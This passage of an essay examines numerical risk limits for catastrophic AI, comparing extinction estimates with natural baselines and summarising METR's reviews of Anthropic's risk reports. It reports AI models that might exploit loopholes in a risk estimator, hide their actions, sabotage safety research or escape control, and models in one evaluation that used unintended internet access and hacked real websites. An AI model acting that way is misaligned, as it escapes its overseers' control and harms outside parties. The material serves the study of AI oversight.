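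The mathematical results assume that the system's prior is broad enough to include the true hypothesis, or one close enough to it. A broad prior reduces the risk of model error but doesn't eliminate it. Bengio and his co-authors have tested the method only in toy settings, where a computer can do the calculations exactly. A real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate them. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. But Bengio lists approximation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the AI learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

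Tiny limits worsen another of Bengio's open problems, which is how to avoid underestimating harm without hugely overestimating it. At 3 × 10^-17 per request, the guardrail would have to block an action if any plausible hypothesis gave it even a one in a billion chance of causing extinction, so it would probably block almost everything. A regulator could exempt requests with no realistic route to catastrophe, such as correcting a recipe, and reserve the allowance for the few that have one. But someone would have to sort the requests and could misclassify some.

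Current methods for predicting rare behaviour fall far short of this level. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict how a new model will behave by replaying about 1.3 million past conversations, but it cannot detect behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### What developers and regulators state

Other industries commonly set numerical limits on risk, but AI developers have mostly set limits on capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, June 2024) found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities.

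Later rules also don't set a tolerable probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

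Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed risk assessments of any developer, but it states its conclusions in words. The headings in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe dangers as "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "low". Such words can cover a wide range of probabilities. In the standard vocabulary of American intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and the lowest category, "almost no chance", means 1% to 5%. Anthropic may have much smaller numbers in mind, but a reader cannot tell whether "very unlikely" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

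Koessler and colleagues explain that developers might avoid numerical limits because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, which are easier to check. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the risk thresholds.

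A natural anchor could be used this way. In one of their examples, a company releases a system that raises the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. If the system's share of extinction risk is 1.1 × 10^-7, the release is within the limit only if fewer than about 1 in 870 such acquisitions would end in human extinction. A regulator could ask biologists to estimate that fraction, then work backwards to the level of biological skill at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The anchor would guide the choice of threshold without anyone having to measure a risk as small as 1.1 × 10^-7 directly.

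A threshold also needs someone to enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandons the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Published estimates of AI risk

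Published estimates of AI risk are usually far higher than natural extinction rates. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". Unlike his estimate of 10% to 20%, this one has a time period, and it works out at about 0.53% per year. They also quote him as saying in 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%", with no time period. They themselves expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

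Other forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists in AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows each estimate spread evenly over its period and divided by each of three possible limits. Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction.

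| Estimate of AI risk | Per year | Divided by 1 in 14,000 | Divided by 1 in 870,000 | Divided by 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 150 | 9,200 | 1.1 million |
| Hinton: 10% within 20 years | 0.53% | 74 | 4,600 | 530,000 |
| Ord: 10% within 100 years | 0.11% | 15 | 920 | 110,000 |
| Tournament specialists: 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 5.5 | 340 | 39,000 |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 0.7 | 42 | 4,900 |

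Most of these estimates exceed even the loosest bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, by a wide margin, so the choice of bound does not change the result. The superforecasters' estimate is below that bound but exceeds the others. A developer who cited it could call AI safer than nature by choosing the bound most likely to overstate natural risk. The comparison also makes AI look safer by spreading its risk over almost eight decades.

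None of these estimates comes from a measurement. Price discusses a similar complaint in connection with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Price argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements when doing nothing is one of the options. Such judgements are enough to reject a risk that exceeds a limit a thousandfold, but approving a system under a limit of 10^-7 takes much better evidence.

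### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public test of such evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates research. In October, it reviewed the August report's discussion of misalignment, the danger that models might, for example, sabotage safety research or escape the company's control.

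The August assessment combines judgements about how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would prevent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through these judgements one by one. Together, the judgements imply that the risk is "very low", but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. This is an informal version of the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend. It raised the rating by one step, whereas in the worked example a small chance of error raised the risk 10,000-fold.

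The judgements also depend heavily on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. Multiplying several small probabilities as if they were independent would therefore greatly understate the risk.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

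In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

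This is far from a natural anchor. Suppose someone thinks, before reading the report, that there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause extinction. If Anthropic's methods would miss half of all such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 0.5%. Lowering it to 1.1 × 10^-7 would require methods that miss no more than about one dangerous model in 87,000. METR did not give a detection rate, but reviewers who doubt that a method would reveal a higher risk do not think it misses so few.

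Limited ability is also a temporary reason for safety, since each new model weakens it. In November, after METR got much wider access to Anthropic's data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. It could not say for certain, even though capability thresholds are supposed to be the easier kind to check.
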